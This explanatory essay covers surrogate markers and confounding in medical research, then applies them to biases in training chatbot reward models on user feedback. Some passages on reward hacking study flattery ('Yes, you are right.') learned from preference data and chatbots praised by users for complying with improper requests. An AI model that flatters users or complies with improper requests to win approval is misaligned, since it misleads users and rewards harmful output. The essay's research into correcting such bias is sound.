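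### The surrogate paradox

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the marker on average and improving the marker helps patients on average, but the treatment harms patients on average. It can happen even if the treatment acts only through the marker.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 70 are sturdy and survive whatever their marker is. The other 30 are frail and survive only if their marker is good. A drug improves the marker in all the sturdy patients but worsens it in six of the frail ones.

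| | Sturdy (70) | Frail (30) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good marker without the drug | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Good marker with the drug | 70 | 24 | 94 |
| Survive without the drug | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Survive with the drug | 70 | 24 | 94 |

The drug raises the share of patients with a good marker by 64 percentage points. The marker affects survival, which would be 100% if everyone's marker were good and 70% if everyone's were bad. Someone who multiplied these two effects would expect the drug to save about 19 lives (0.64 × 0.30 × 100), but it kills six people. This simplifies an example from Chen and colleagues that Yin and colleagues reproduce, in which the three effects are +62, +30 and −5 percentage points.

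The marker predicts survival perfectly among the treated patients, since all 94 with a good marker survive and all six with a bad one die. Finding the problem requires comparing them with the untreated patients, with deaths recorded in both groups. Untreated patients with a bad marker all survive because they are sturdy, while treated patients with a bad marker all die because they are frail. So the marker fails Prentice's first condition, even though the drug acts only through the marker. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that even a marker that satisfies his conditions may have no causal link between the treatment's effects on the marker and on the outcome, because the conditions don't account for causes that the two share.

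Yin and colleagues give a method that can rule out the paradox before anyone has outcome data on the new drug. They assume that the drug acts only through the marker and that researchers already know how much the marker affects the outcome. If that effect is large enough, the paradox is impossible. For the 100 patients, the threshold is the share who still have a bad marker on the drug (6%) plus the share who have a good marker and survive without the drug (30%). The marker's effect on survival would have to exceed 36 percentage points, and it is only 30, so the paradox remains possible. The method depends on its assumptions, and the drugs in CAST may also have acted by other routes.

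Tyler VanderWeele's three questions, which appear in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, offer a less mathematical check. Could the treatment cause harm without acting through the marker? Could confounding explain why the marker predicts the outcome? Could the treatment change the marker in some people while the outcome depends on the marker in others? If the answer to all three is "probably not", there is more reason for confidence. But the answers depend on judgement, and cardiologists in the early 1980s might well have answered "probably not" each time.

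Some researchers use "surrogate paradox" more loosely, requiring only that the marker predict the outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* counts the antiarrhythmic drugs as an example on that basis. Under the stricter definition, we would also need to know that suppressing extra beats helps patients when nothing else changes, and we can't learn that from CAST.

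### Testing a marker across many trials

To judge treatments by a marker, researchers need to know whether treatments with larger effects on the marker also have larger effects on the outcome, not just that patients with better markers do better. They can compare these effects if they have many randomised trials that measured both the marker and the outcome.

Each trial supplies two numbers, the treatment's effect on the marker (α) and its effect on the outcome (β). In the simplest version, analysts fit a line through the trials:

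βᵢ = a + b × αᵢ + eᵢ

Here i is the trial and eᵢ is how far it lies from the line. Suppose four drugs lower a marker by 5, 10, 15 and 20 units and cut deaths by 4%, 8%, 12% and 16%. A fifth drug that lowers the marker by 12 units should then cut deaths by just under 10%. If the four drugs had instead changed deaths by −12%, +3%, −4% and +8%, the marker would not help predict the fifth drug's effect on deaths, even if it predicted well which patients died within each trial.

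This is much better evidence than a correlation among patients, because random assignment protects both α and β from confounding. But the comparison between trials is still observational. Trials differ in their drugs, patients and length, and any of these differences could produce a misleading line. The prediction also depends on the new drug resembling the old ones.

It is hard to say how often accepted markers pass this test, partly because so few could be tested. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* noted in 2003 that there were seldom enough data to use the method routinely and that its predictions could be very uncertain. DeMets describes the record of surrogates in large trials as very mixed and recommends relying on them as little as possible. His examples are mostly well-known failures, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them, just as we couldn't estimate one for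 observational studies from the hormone and vitamin E cases.

A single pass rate would also hide that a marker can work for one class of drugs and not for another. Statins lower LDL cholesterol and reduce cardiovascular events and deaths. Castro still recommends lowering LDL further in people with high Lp(a), because doctors know that it works. But hormone therapy after menopause also lowers cholesterol, and it didn't prevent heart disease in the trials. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter, yet more people died. These treatments probably had other effects that cancelled or outweighed the benefit of lowering LDL.

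A fall in LDL is therefore fairly good evidence that a new statin helps patients, but if a drug works in a new way, the fall is a reason to run a trial that counts heart attacks and deaths.

### A perfect trial of the wrong outcome

A randomized trial can estimate E[S(x)], the average marker value if everyone got treatment x, without confounding. But the treatment's effect on the marker S can still differ from its effect on the outcome Y.

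If the CAST trial had enrolled a million patients and measured only extra heartbeats, the drugs would have looked excellent, with a tiny p-value and a very narrow confidence interval. A harmful chatbot could look just as good in an A/B test that measures only how many of a million users liked its responses.

A marker can predict one outcome perfectly and still miss other harms, which may appear in another part of the body or after researchers measure the marker. Deaths from causes other than cardiovascular disease also seemed to rise among patients taking torcetrapib, and a perfect surrogate for heart attacks would have missed those deaths.

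## Is a small effect a reason for distrust?

Many epidemiologists trust large effects more than small ones, because ordinary bias can easily produce a relative risk of 1.2 but can hardly produce one of 10. Suppose a trait doubles people's risk of a disease, and 60% of the people who take a useless treatment have the trait, compared with 30% of those who don't take it. The treated group will have 1.23 times the risk of the untreated group. Even if everyone in the treated group had the trait and nobody in the untreated group did, the ratio would be only 2. A ratio of 10 would require a trait that raised the risk at least tenfold, which somebody would probably have noticed.

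The hormone cohorts reported a large benefit that the trials didn't confirm. Looking for small effects would be a convenient way to spot unreliable results, since anyone can read an effect's size off the results, but it would have missed this case.

### Smoking and the missing gene

In the 1950s, researchers found that cigarette smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. Nobody could ethically run a trial that assigned people to smoke, and the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009), replied by working out how strong such a gene would have to be to explain the difference.

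Suppose that smoking is harmless, that the gene multiplies the risk of cancer by k, and that a share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers carry it. The relative risk for smokers is then

RR = (1 + (k − 1)p₁) / (1 + (k − 1)p₀).

This ratio stays below p₁/p₀ however large k is. To explain a ninefold risk, the gene would therefore have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. That would be impossible if more than one in nine non-smokers carried it, because over 100% of smokers would have to carry it. The ratio also can't exceed k.

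A later study matched 36,975 heavy smokers with non-smokers of similar age, education, drinking habits and health. The smokers died of lung cancer 9.17 times as often (95% confidence interval 5.04 to 18.28), as Zhang and Small (2026) recount in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*. In 2012 researchers found gene variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer. At a given level of smoking, the odds of lung cancer were 1.7 times as high for people with two copies as for people with none. Fisher was right that such a gene might exist, but its effect is far too small to explain the difference between smokers and non-smokers.

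In *The Environment and Disease*, the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) listed nine aspects of an association to consider before calling it causal, and put strength first. In the 1910s, chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer about 200 times as often as workers without special exposure to tar or mineral oils. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at most twice as often as non-smokers. Hill thought smoking probably did cause some of those deaths, but he found it much easier here to imagine other explanations, such as diet or lack of exercise.

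Hill also warned against dismissing slight associations, though his examples don't quite fit Cornfield's argument, which concerns relative risk. Hill noted that few people who carry the meningococcus get meningococcal meningitis. But nobody gets it without the bacterium, so the relative risk is enormous even though the absolute risk is low. Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* traces epidemiologists' habit of judging causes by relative effects to Cornfield's paper.

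### A threshold of three

By the 1990s some prominent researchers had turned the argument into a rule of thumb. The journalist Gary Taubes collected several versions in *Epidemiology faces its limits* (1995). Marcia Angell of the New England Journal of Medicine generally looked for a relative risk of at least 3 before accepting a paper, particularly if the finding was new or biologically implausible. Robert Temple, the FDA's director of drug evaluation, said to "forget it" if the relative risk was below 3 or 4. The epidemiologist Richard Doll wanted even the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 3. He had once co-written a study that wrongly linked a blood-pressure drug with up to four times the risk of breast cancer. John Bailar, an epidemiologist at McGill University, objected that there was no reliable way to choose a dividing line.

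Requiring a relative risk of at least 3 would have discarded many associations that health authorities now accept. McCullough, Maliniak and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiology beyond its limits*, looked up 41 associations that Taubes had presented as doubtful. They classed 11 as causal, including those between alcohol and breast cancer, radon in homes and lung cancer, and sunlamps and melanoma. Only one of the 11 had a relative risk of 3 or more. Another five turned out not to be causal, such as the one between coffee and pancreatic cancer.

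The count of 11 may be slightly too high. It includes red meat and colon cancer, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency calls red meat only "probably" carcinogenic. The authorities also relied heavily on observational research, so their agreement confirms an association less strongly than a trial would. The other 25 associations were still unsettled after a quarter of a century, which supports Taubes's complaint that weak associations are hard to resolve.

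### The E-value

Instead of a fixed threshold, VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed reporting how strong a confounder would have to be to explain a result. Suppose a confounder is a times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies the risk by b. The largest relative risk it can produce on its own is

B = a × b / (a + b − 1).

In the earlier example of the useless pill, careless people made up 80% of the non-takers and 20% of the takers, so a is 4. Careless people had three times the risk of careful people, so b is 3 and B is 2. The non-takers had 1.86 times the takers' risk, a little below the maximum of 2.

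The E-value is the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need, with both treatment and outcome, to explain away a result. To find it, we set a and b equal and B equal to the observed relative risk, which gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If the relative risk is below 1, we first invert it.

For a relative risk of 1.2, the E-value is 1.2 + √(1.2 × 0.2), or 1.69. A confounder could explain this result if it were 1.69 times as common in the treated group and multiplied the risk by 1.69. Smoking could easily meet both conditions. If 51% of the treated group and 30% of the untreated group smoked, smoking would be 1.7 times as common in the treated group, and it multiplies the risk of some diseases by much more than that.

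The nurses' estimate for estrogen was 0.56, which is 1.79 when inverted. Its E-value is 1.79 + √(1.79 × 0.79), or about 3. To explain away the estimate, a confounder would have to be three times as common in one group and triple the risk, beyond what the researchers had adjusted for. The end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, 0.80, has an E-value of 1.8. In 1991, an E-value of 3 might have given readers too much confidence in the estimate.

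The table gives the E-values for several claims, calculated from their relative risks.

| Exposure and outcome | Relative risk | E-value | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, lung cancer | 9.17 | 17.8 | Accepted as causal |
| Flu vaccine, death before the flu season | 0.39 | 4.6 | True effect should be close to zero |
| Caffeine in pregnancy, low birth weight | 2.3 | 4.0 | No effect in a related trial |
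| Estrogen, coronary disease | 0.56 | 3.0 | No clear effect in a trial |
| Vitamin E, cardiovascular disease in men | 0.63 | 2.6 | No benefit in large trials |
| Alcohol, breast cancer | About 1.5 | 2.4 | Accepted as causal |
| Early childbirth, breast cancer | About 0.7 | 2.2 | Accepted as causal |

I chose these claims because their outcomes are fairly well known, so they don't measure how often the E-value misleads. But apart from smoking, the effects that seem to be real have lower E-values than the ones that don't. The caffeine estimate was also very imprecise. Its confidence interval began at 1.1, and Zhang and Small point out that even slight confounding could account for an effect that small.

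The E-value covers only confounding, not other flaws such as starting follow-up too late, as the hormone cohorts did. It is calculated from the relative risk alone, so it doesn't show which confounders exist or how common they are. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values*, worry that researchers will calculate it automatically and use it as an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. Even if a single confounder with an effect of 3 seems unlikely, people who take vitamins may differ from others in dozens of smaller ways that add up.

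VanderWeele and Ding accept that an E-value needs context. An E-value of 2.5 is more reassuring in a study that adjusted for education, income, occupation and wealth than in one that adjusted only for having a college degree. Even a confounder as strong as the E-value might not explain the result, for example if the confounder is rare.

Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) found that few papers using E-values concluded that confounding threatened their results, and that the E-values in those few papers overlapped with those in the rest. More recently, *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk of preeclampsia* (2026) reports an E-value of 1.73, which corresponds to a relative risk of only about 1.2, yet calls the association "moderately robust". In defence of the E-value, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) note in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting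 of E-values* that 52 of the 69 comparison papers in Blum, Tan and Ioannidis's review did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

### More data, same bias

A very large dataset can make a small effect look certain. Suppose a useless treatment appears harmful because sicker people take it, so that 12% of people who take it have a heart attack, compared with 10% of those who don't. The table shows what studies of different sizes would report if they found exactly those rates.

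| People in each group | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | E-value for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 0.93 to 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.20 | 1.11 to 1.30 | 1.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.20 | 1.19 to 1.21 | 1.67 |

The true relative risk is 1, and only the smallest study's interval includes it. Extra data reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but the estimate stays at 1.20 because the bias is the same in every study. As the biostatistician Norman Breslow explained to Taubes, confidence limits account only for random variation. The E-value for the lower limit rises with sample size, but it can't exceed 1.69, the E-value for the estimate.

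P-values and E-values can therefore rank findings differently. In one study cited by VanderWeele and Ding, breastfed children had 0.80 times the usual risk of leukemia, with a p-value below 0.001 and an E-value of 1.8. In another, women who had breastfed for 6 to 12 months had half the odds of ovarian cancer, with a p-value of 0.006 and an E-value of 3.4. The link with leukemia is less likely to be due to chance, but weaker confounding could explain it. But the ovarian cancer study had not adjusted for social class, so its higher E-value is not very reassuring.

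*Making Big Data Useful for Health Care* describes a search of Swedish national registries that tested 560 medicines one at a time. Almost a third were statistically associated with a higher risk of cancer. It is hard to believe that so many medicines cause cancer, and the people who take them probably differ from those who don't.

### Why a surprisingly large effect is also suspect

When researchers search many associations and publish only the strongest, the published associations are usually overestimates. Suppose a treatment cuts deaths from 10% to 8%, and many teams test it in trials with 200 patients per group. A trial this small typically needs a gap of 5 or 6 percentage points to reach statistical significance. If journals publish only the significant results, the published benefit will be more than twice the real one, even though every trial was properly randomised. *Design and analysis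 of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* noted in 1976 that the first few published studies almost always overestimate a new treatment's benefit if only large differences get published.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (2012), Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis examined 85,002 comparisons from systematic reviews, each covering one treatment and one outcome. In 9.7% of the comparisons, the first published trial had reported a statistically significant odds ratio of at least 5. These trials were small, with a median of 18 events such as deaths or recoveries. When the reviewers combined them with later trials, 90% of the effects shrank, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. The combined figures still include the first trial, so the later trials on their own presumably found even smaller effects.

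An odds ratio of 4.20 is still large, so an effect that shrinks may well be real. But only 3.6% of the comparisons with a very large first result were about deaths, against 11.6% of those where no trial had found such an effect. Laboratory measures were about three times as common in the first group as in the second. Oxygenating the blood outside the body, for newborns with severe respiratory failure, was the only treatment in the whole collection with a large, well-supported benefit for survival. StatsChat's *Use this new treatment while it still works* (2012) gives bed-wetting alarms for children and a drug that relieves the symptoms of ulcerative colitis as examples of less dramatic benefits that held up.

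The pattern continued during the pandemic. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reports that small trials gave odds ratios on average 15% more favourable than large trials did, and 19% more favourable if they came out before the first large trial.

Effect size does not reliably separate treatments that work from those that don't. Before effective HIV drugs arrived, 25 randomised trials had reported significant effects on survival. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* reports that the effects were similar in size for treatments that doctors later approved, disputed or rejected.

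### Comparing the effect with the likely bias

Most treatments that work have modest effects, as Ioannidis told the Los Angeles Times (*Striking study results, little reliability*, 2012). In the trials already described, spironolactone cut deaths from heart failure by 30%, and the diabetes drug in LEADER cut cardiovascular events by 13%. An observational study that measured either effect exactly would have found it far too small to meet Temple's threshold.

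Small benefits also matter, because a treatment that lowers a death rate from 10% to 9% saves 10,000 lives for every million patients. A randomised trial would need about 27,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which is expensive but possible. No number of participants would be enough in an observational study whose bias could be as large as the benefit.

The size of the possible bias depends on how people came to be treated. Zhang and Small describe a study of people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier. The study included only crashes where the driver was not at fault. Of the bereaved, 31% could not shake off the blues on at least three of the past seven days, compared with 10% of similar people who had not lost anyone. The lower end of the confidence interval for the difference was only 6 percentage points, but even that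 would be fairly convincing, because being hit by another driver is close to random.

By contrast, vitamin C appeared to greatly prolong the lives of cancer patients. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took large doses with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The vitamin C group survived about 210 days on average and the others about 50. Even the lower end of the confidence interval was a gain of 100 days. But the comparison didn't adjust for the stage of the disease, and a reviewer at the National Cancer Institute found evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier in the course of their disease. Randomised trials later found no effect on survival.

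Some effects are so dramatic that bias is very unlikely to explain them. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues argue in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* that this depends on how large the effect is compared with patients' expected progress without treatment, and how quickly it appears. If patients with a stable condition almost never recover, but nearly all of them recover within minutes of treatment, doctors hardly need a trial. Preventive treatments seldom produce evidence like that, because most people who take them would have stayed well anyway.

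The placebo and flu vaccine studies give some idea of the likely bias in studies of preventive treatments that people choose for themselves. The estimate of 0.56 for estrogen was within the range that bias alone can produce. An estimate of 0.9 from the same kind of study would have been even weaker evidence of benefit, but it would not have shown that the treatment was useless.

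## How do the same biases enter user feedback, and can statistics remove them?

A diagnosis enters a medical record only if someone is ill and also sees a doctor, so records can make people who seldom see a doctor look healthier than they are. Similarly, a chatbot's log includes a like or a copy only if a user approved of the response and also acted on that approval. If developers train on the log without correcting for this, they reward responses partly for how likely users who approve of them are to like or copy them.

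Researchers have proposed several statistical corrections for this and related biases. These can work, but they need information that ordinary logs rarely contain.

### Approval without action

Wang and colleagues, who pointed out that people copy factual answers but not friendly chat, write the problem as

Y = Y* × T.

Y* is 1 if the user approved of the response and 0 if not. T is 1 if the user was ready to act on that opinion and 0 if not. Y is 1 if the log shows that the user copied the response, which requires both Y* and T to be 1. Developers want to know Y* but see only Y.

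Suppose users approve of 60% of factual answers and copy half of those, and approve of 80% of conversational answers but copy only a tenth of those. In the log, users will have copied 30% of the factual answers and 8% of the conversational ones. A reward model trained to predict copies would score the factual answers nearly four times as high, although users approved of the conversational ones more often.

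Some of this error is harmless. Many training methods compare several responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter if every answer to a factual question gets a high score. The error matters when a prompt allows either style. If someone writes that they have had a bad day, a reward mined from copies will score a numbered list of coping strategies above a sympathetic reply.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, ImplicitRM, divides responses into four groups. They are shown here with the numbers from the example, assuming that users who disapprove are as ready to act as those who approve.

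| Group | Approved | Ready to act | Copy in the log | Per 100 factual answers | Per 100 conversational answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30 | 8 |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 20 | 2 |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 30 | 72 |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 20 | 18 |

Only the top row leaves a trace, and the other three look identical in the log. But if we knew the approval rate y and the action rate t for a kind of response, we could work out how likely it is that a user approved of a response without copying it:

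P(approved | no copy) = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt).

This is 43% for the factual answers and 78% for the conversational ones. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as partial labels. Let w be the probability that the user approved, which is 1 for any copied response, and let ŷ be the reward model's own estimate. Training minimises the average of

−[w log ŷ + (1 − w) log(1 − ŷ)].

Among 100 conversational answers, the 8 copied ones count fully as approved and the other 92 count as about 0.78 each, which adds up to the correct number, 80.

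Since nobody knows y and t in advance, ImplicitRM trains a second model to estimate t. It alternates between calculating the group probabilities from the current estimates and updating both models while holding those probabilities fixed. Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct.

Copies alone aren't enough to tell whether the estimates are correct. A copy rate of 30% fits 60% approval with half of the users acting, but it also fits 30% approval with everyone acting. If the procedure starts from the second pair of numbers, it stays there, because with t at 1 it treats every uncopied response as unapproved and the estimate of y remains at 30%. Choosing between the two pairs requires something besides the copies, such as assumptions about how approval and action vary from one response to another.

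To test ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues took datasets that already contained ratings and simulated users copying responses. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that a reward model accounts for. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the naive method, which treats every uncopied response as disliked, had an R² of 0.15, the best rival correction had 0.48, and ImplicitRM had 0.52. On HelpSteer, the naive method had 0.12 and ImplicitRM had 0.31.

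The improvement is large, but the simulation was easier than real life. A simulated user's chance of acting depended on whether the response was good, not on the kind of prompt, so the experiment never recreated the contrast between factual and conversational answers. The "true" ratings in UltraFeedback came from the language model GPT-4, not from users. The main experiments also started from an existing reward model, which could already tell good responses from bad ones to some extent. That can't fully explain the improvement, because R² on a safety dataset still rose from 0.48 to 0.75 when the team started from an ordinary language model instead.

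The naive method did worst when few users acted on their approval. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 below ImplicitRM's when users copied one in ten of the responses they approved of, and only 0.10 below when they copied nine in ten. Meta's users put a heart on about one message in a thousand. If they approved of half the messages, they put a heart on 0.2% of the ones they approved of, a far lower rate than any in the simulation.

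ImplicitRM also assumes that users copy an answer only when they approve of it. Wang and colleagues mention misclicks as an exception, and people may also copy an answer to show a friend how bad it is.

### Readers who choose what they read

Even if every reader left a rating, the ratings could mislead, because readers choose what to read. The hate speech example from Lin and colleagues shows this problem. Suppose a site has a hateful post and a civil one. If everybody rated both out of 10, the hateful post would average 3 and the civil one 7. But the people who choose to read the hateful post give it an average of 8.

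Suppose a language model writes the hateful post 20% of the time and the civil one 80% of the time. Its true value, the average rating if random people read what it writes, is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.2. The estimate from the site's ratings would be 7.2. A model that writes only the hateful post would get a higher estimate, 8, although its true value is 3.

Random assignment solves this. If researchers show each post to a random half of the annotators, the average ratings are 3 for the hateful post and 7 for the civil one. The only remaining problem is that the posts appear equally often in the data, while the language model writes the civil one four times as often as the hateful one. To correct for that, analysts multiply each rating by the post's frequency in the model's output divided by its frequency in the data, which is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for the hateful post and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for the civil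 one. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 7 = 6.2.

The general version takes two steps. Let g(x) be the average rating if everyone read text x, the quantity written earlier as E[Y(x)]. Let F(x) be the probability that the language model writes x, and R(x) the probability that the researchers assign it. The model's value is

V = Σ F(x) g(x) = Σ R(x) × [F(x) / R(x)] × g(x).

This only multiplies and divides by R(x). The next step replaces g(x) with the ratings that people actually gave:

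V = average over the assigned texts of [F(X) / R(X)] × Y.

That replacement is valid under random assignment because the people who read x are like everyone else, so their average rating is g(x). If readers choose their own texts, the same formula gives 7.2, because the weights correct for how often each text appears but can't correct for who read it.

Lin and colleagues call this method causal preference optimisation. It can only be used to evaluate texts that had some chance of appearing in the data. If R(x) is zero, there are no ratings of x to reweight, just as studies of people who ate carrots included nobody taking high-dose capsules. And if the language model writes a text far more often than the researchers assigned it, a few ratings get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable.

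To reduce the instability, they add a model that predicts ratings, ĝ, which can learn from a much larger and messier dataset:

V = average over the assigned texts of [F(X) / R(X)] × (Y − ĝ(X)) + average over the language model's own texts of ĝ(X).

The last term is the predictive model's estimate, and the rest corrects it using the model's errors on the randomised data. Suppose ĝ was trained on data from the site and predicts 8 for the hateful post and 7 for the civil one. The last term is then 7.2. The correction is 0.5 × 0.4 × (3 − 8) + 0.5 × 1.6 × (7 − 7) = −1, which brings the total back to 6.2. If ĝ had been right, its errors would have averaged zero and the answer would be correct even with the wrong weights. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is correct if either the weights or the predictions are right.

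Lin and colleagues show that the last term on its own is mathematically equivalent to a standard way of training on a reward model. Developers who fit a reward model to ratings and then maximise its score are therefore using ĝ without the correction. That may be fine when ĝ comes from randomised ratings, but when it is mined from observational data, any bias in it goes uncorrected.

In one experiment, Lin and colleagues used texts about the Hong Kong democracy protests that earlier researchers had randomly assigned to readers, who rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong. The team then trained ĝ on ratings with the sign reversed, so that it learned the opposite of the truth. The method that relied on ĝ alone produced significantly worse texts than it did with the original ratings, while the doubly robust method's texts did not get worse. GPT-4 judged which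 texts were better. People agreed with each other only slightly on the same task (a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between methods mean little.

The protection comes from random assignment, which makes R known. Without it, ĝ itself has to be correct, and Lin and colleagues say this requires knowing all the confounders, which analysts of text rarely do. The randomised sample can be much smaller than the log it corrects, but it has to involve people who want what users want. If paid annotators and users want different things, as Han and colleagues argue, randomised ratings from annotators will correct the log towards the annotators' preferences.

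Since a chatbot picks its words partly at random, with probabilities that the developer can calculate, R may be known even for an ordinary log. In practice, the weights quickly become extreme. If a new model is 5% more likely than the old one to pick each word of a 200-word response, the weight is 1.05 to the power of 200, or about 17,000, and one rating outweighs thousands of others. The weights also don't correct for users who approve but never click.

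### Users who write their own prompts

Chatbot users also decide what to ask, and the people who ask a question may judge its answers differently than other users would. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like detailed answers full of jargon.

Suppose experts are 10% of users but ask 80% of the niche medical questions. Given a technical answer and a plain one, 90% of experts and 20% of other users prefer the technical one. In the log, the technical answer wins 76% of the time. If all users judged the same pair, it would win 27% of the time. The logged preference is right for the experts, but a reward model with no information about who is asking will also score the technical answer higher when the question comes from a worried patient.

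Showing each user two responses side by side doesn't prevent this, because the experts sincerely prefer the jargon.

An obvious remedy is to record what kind of user is asking and let the reward depend on it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on a dataset in which some people judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The helpfulness group mostly wrote ordinary requests, and the harmlessness group wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. They varied how closely the type of prompt matched the user's goal, using artificial labels for combinations missing from the original data.

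When users' goals and prompt types matched perfectly, every reward model predicted well for familiar combinations. For new ones, such as a helpfulness judge facing a provocative prompt, accuracy was just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the models were given each user's goal, which a real log wouldn't contain. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the combinations more, and a design that discouraged the reward model from relying on prompt type improved it further.

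Adjustment failed here because the data had no examples of some combinations. The HERS trial left the same kind of gap because it enrolled only women with heart disease.

Features of the responses can also be too closely correlated to separate their effects. In UltraFeedback, truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on data with a correlation of 0.6 and got 67.8% accuracy on similar data, but only 59.7% on data where the correlation was negative. A language model in training can produce similarly unfamiliar responses, such as one that follows instructions perfectly but is false.

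They conclude that better architectures have limits and that developers should change how they collect the data, by assigning prompts at random or deliberately varying one feature at a time.

### Making a reward ignore length or flattery

If developers already know that a reward favours long or flattering responses, they can try to train that preference out of it. Ideally, the score would stay the same if a response became longer and nothing else changed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call this counterfactual invariance. They can't test it directly, because nobody can lengthen a response without changing something else. Instead, they sort responses by length and add a training penalty when the scores of short and long responses are distributed differently.

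They tried the same idea on flattery. In their training data, "Yes, you are right." came before 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. After ordinary training, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 93% of test prompts. With the penalty, that share fell to 63%, or to 20% when they applied the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses.

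The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a phrase, but not that the model stopped endorsing false claims, because the users in the prompts suggested the correct answer and were only unsure of it. The penalty can also lower accuracy. In a related sentiment test, the separate version raised accuracy on restaurant reviews but cut it from 74% to 56% on film reviews that mentioned music.

The team point out that equal scores are necessary for invariance but don't guarantee it. Equal scores may not always be desirable either. If hard questions need longer answers and annotators rightly prefer them, forcing short and long responses to score alike throws away information about quality.

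This penalty works only for a bias that somebody has thought of. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to work without a list of known biases. The reward model splits its internal description of a response into two parts and calculates the score from only one of them. A second model predicts people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the description so that this predictor fails. This is intended to put everything relevant to quality in the part that determines the score, and features such as length and style in the other.

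They also planted a phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", mostly before preferred responses. An ordinary reward model trained on this data was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while their model lost only 1.7 points. Their model's scores also hardly changed with answer length on maths problems.

It is less clear why the method should work in general. The part that determines the score learns to predict which response people prefer, and the planted phrase did help predict that. Nothing in the data marks the phrase as irrelevant. The method also limits how much information that part can hold, which may exclude superficial features but is not guaranteed to.

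Both teams worked with annotators' preferences between pairs of responses, but mined rewards raise a harder problem. If compliments cause users to give a response more hearts, there is no confounding to remove, and the reward is wrong only because hearts are a poor surrogate for benefit to the user. Someone has to decide that compliments shouldn't count. The 2025 team acknowledge this in a footnote, explaining that by "true" causality they mean what the person using the method believes is true.

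### What real chat logs contain

Most of these experiments used simulated feedback or planted biases. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied real conversations from two public collections. They used a language model to find messages in which users praised or criticised the previous response.

Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read the conversations, they found users praising the chatbot for not refusing improper requests, and sometimes encouraging it to go further. The hate speech problem therefore occurs in actual data, and a developer who treated praise as a sign of quality would partly be rewarding the chatbot for complying with such requests.

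Liu and colleagues then trained two small models on the feedback. Simply promoting praised responses and suppressing criticised ones gave mixed results. Mistral mostly improved, while Vicuna gained almost nothing on MT-Bench, a test of short questions, and got worse on WildBench, a test of harder ones.

They also tried to use what the critics had written. A stronger model rewrote the criticised responses, either from scratch or after reading the user's complaint, and they trained the small models on the rewrites. The table shows the scores; higher is better.

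| Model and source of chats | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Reading the complaint helped in three of four cases on the easy test and hurt in all four on the hard one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hard questions come with clear instructions, and that a model trained to guess what users want but haven't said may follow instructions less closely.

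The tests may also have been unfair to feedback. GPT-4 graded both tests, and Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such judges often overlook the improvements feedback brings. They took 1,000 real complaints and had two models revise the criticised responses with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. For the smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%.

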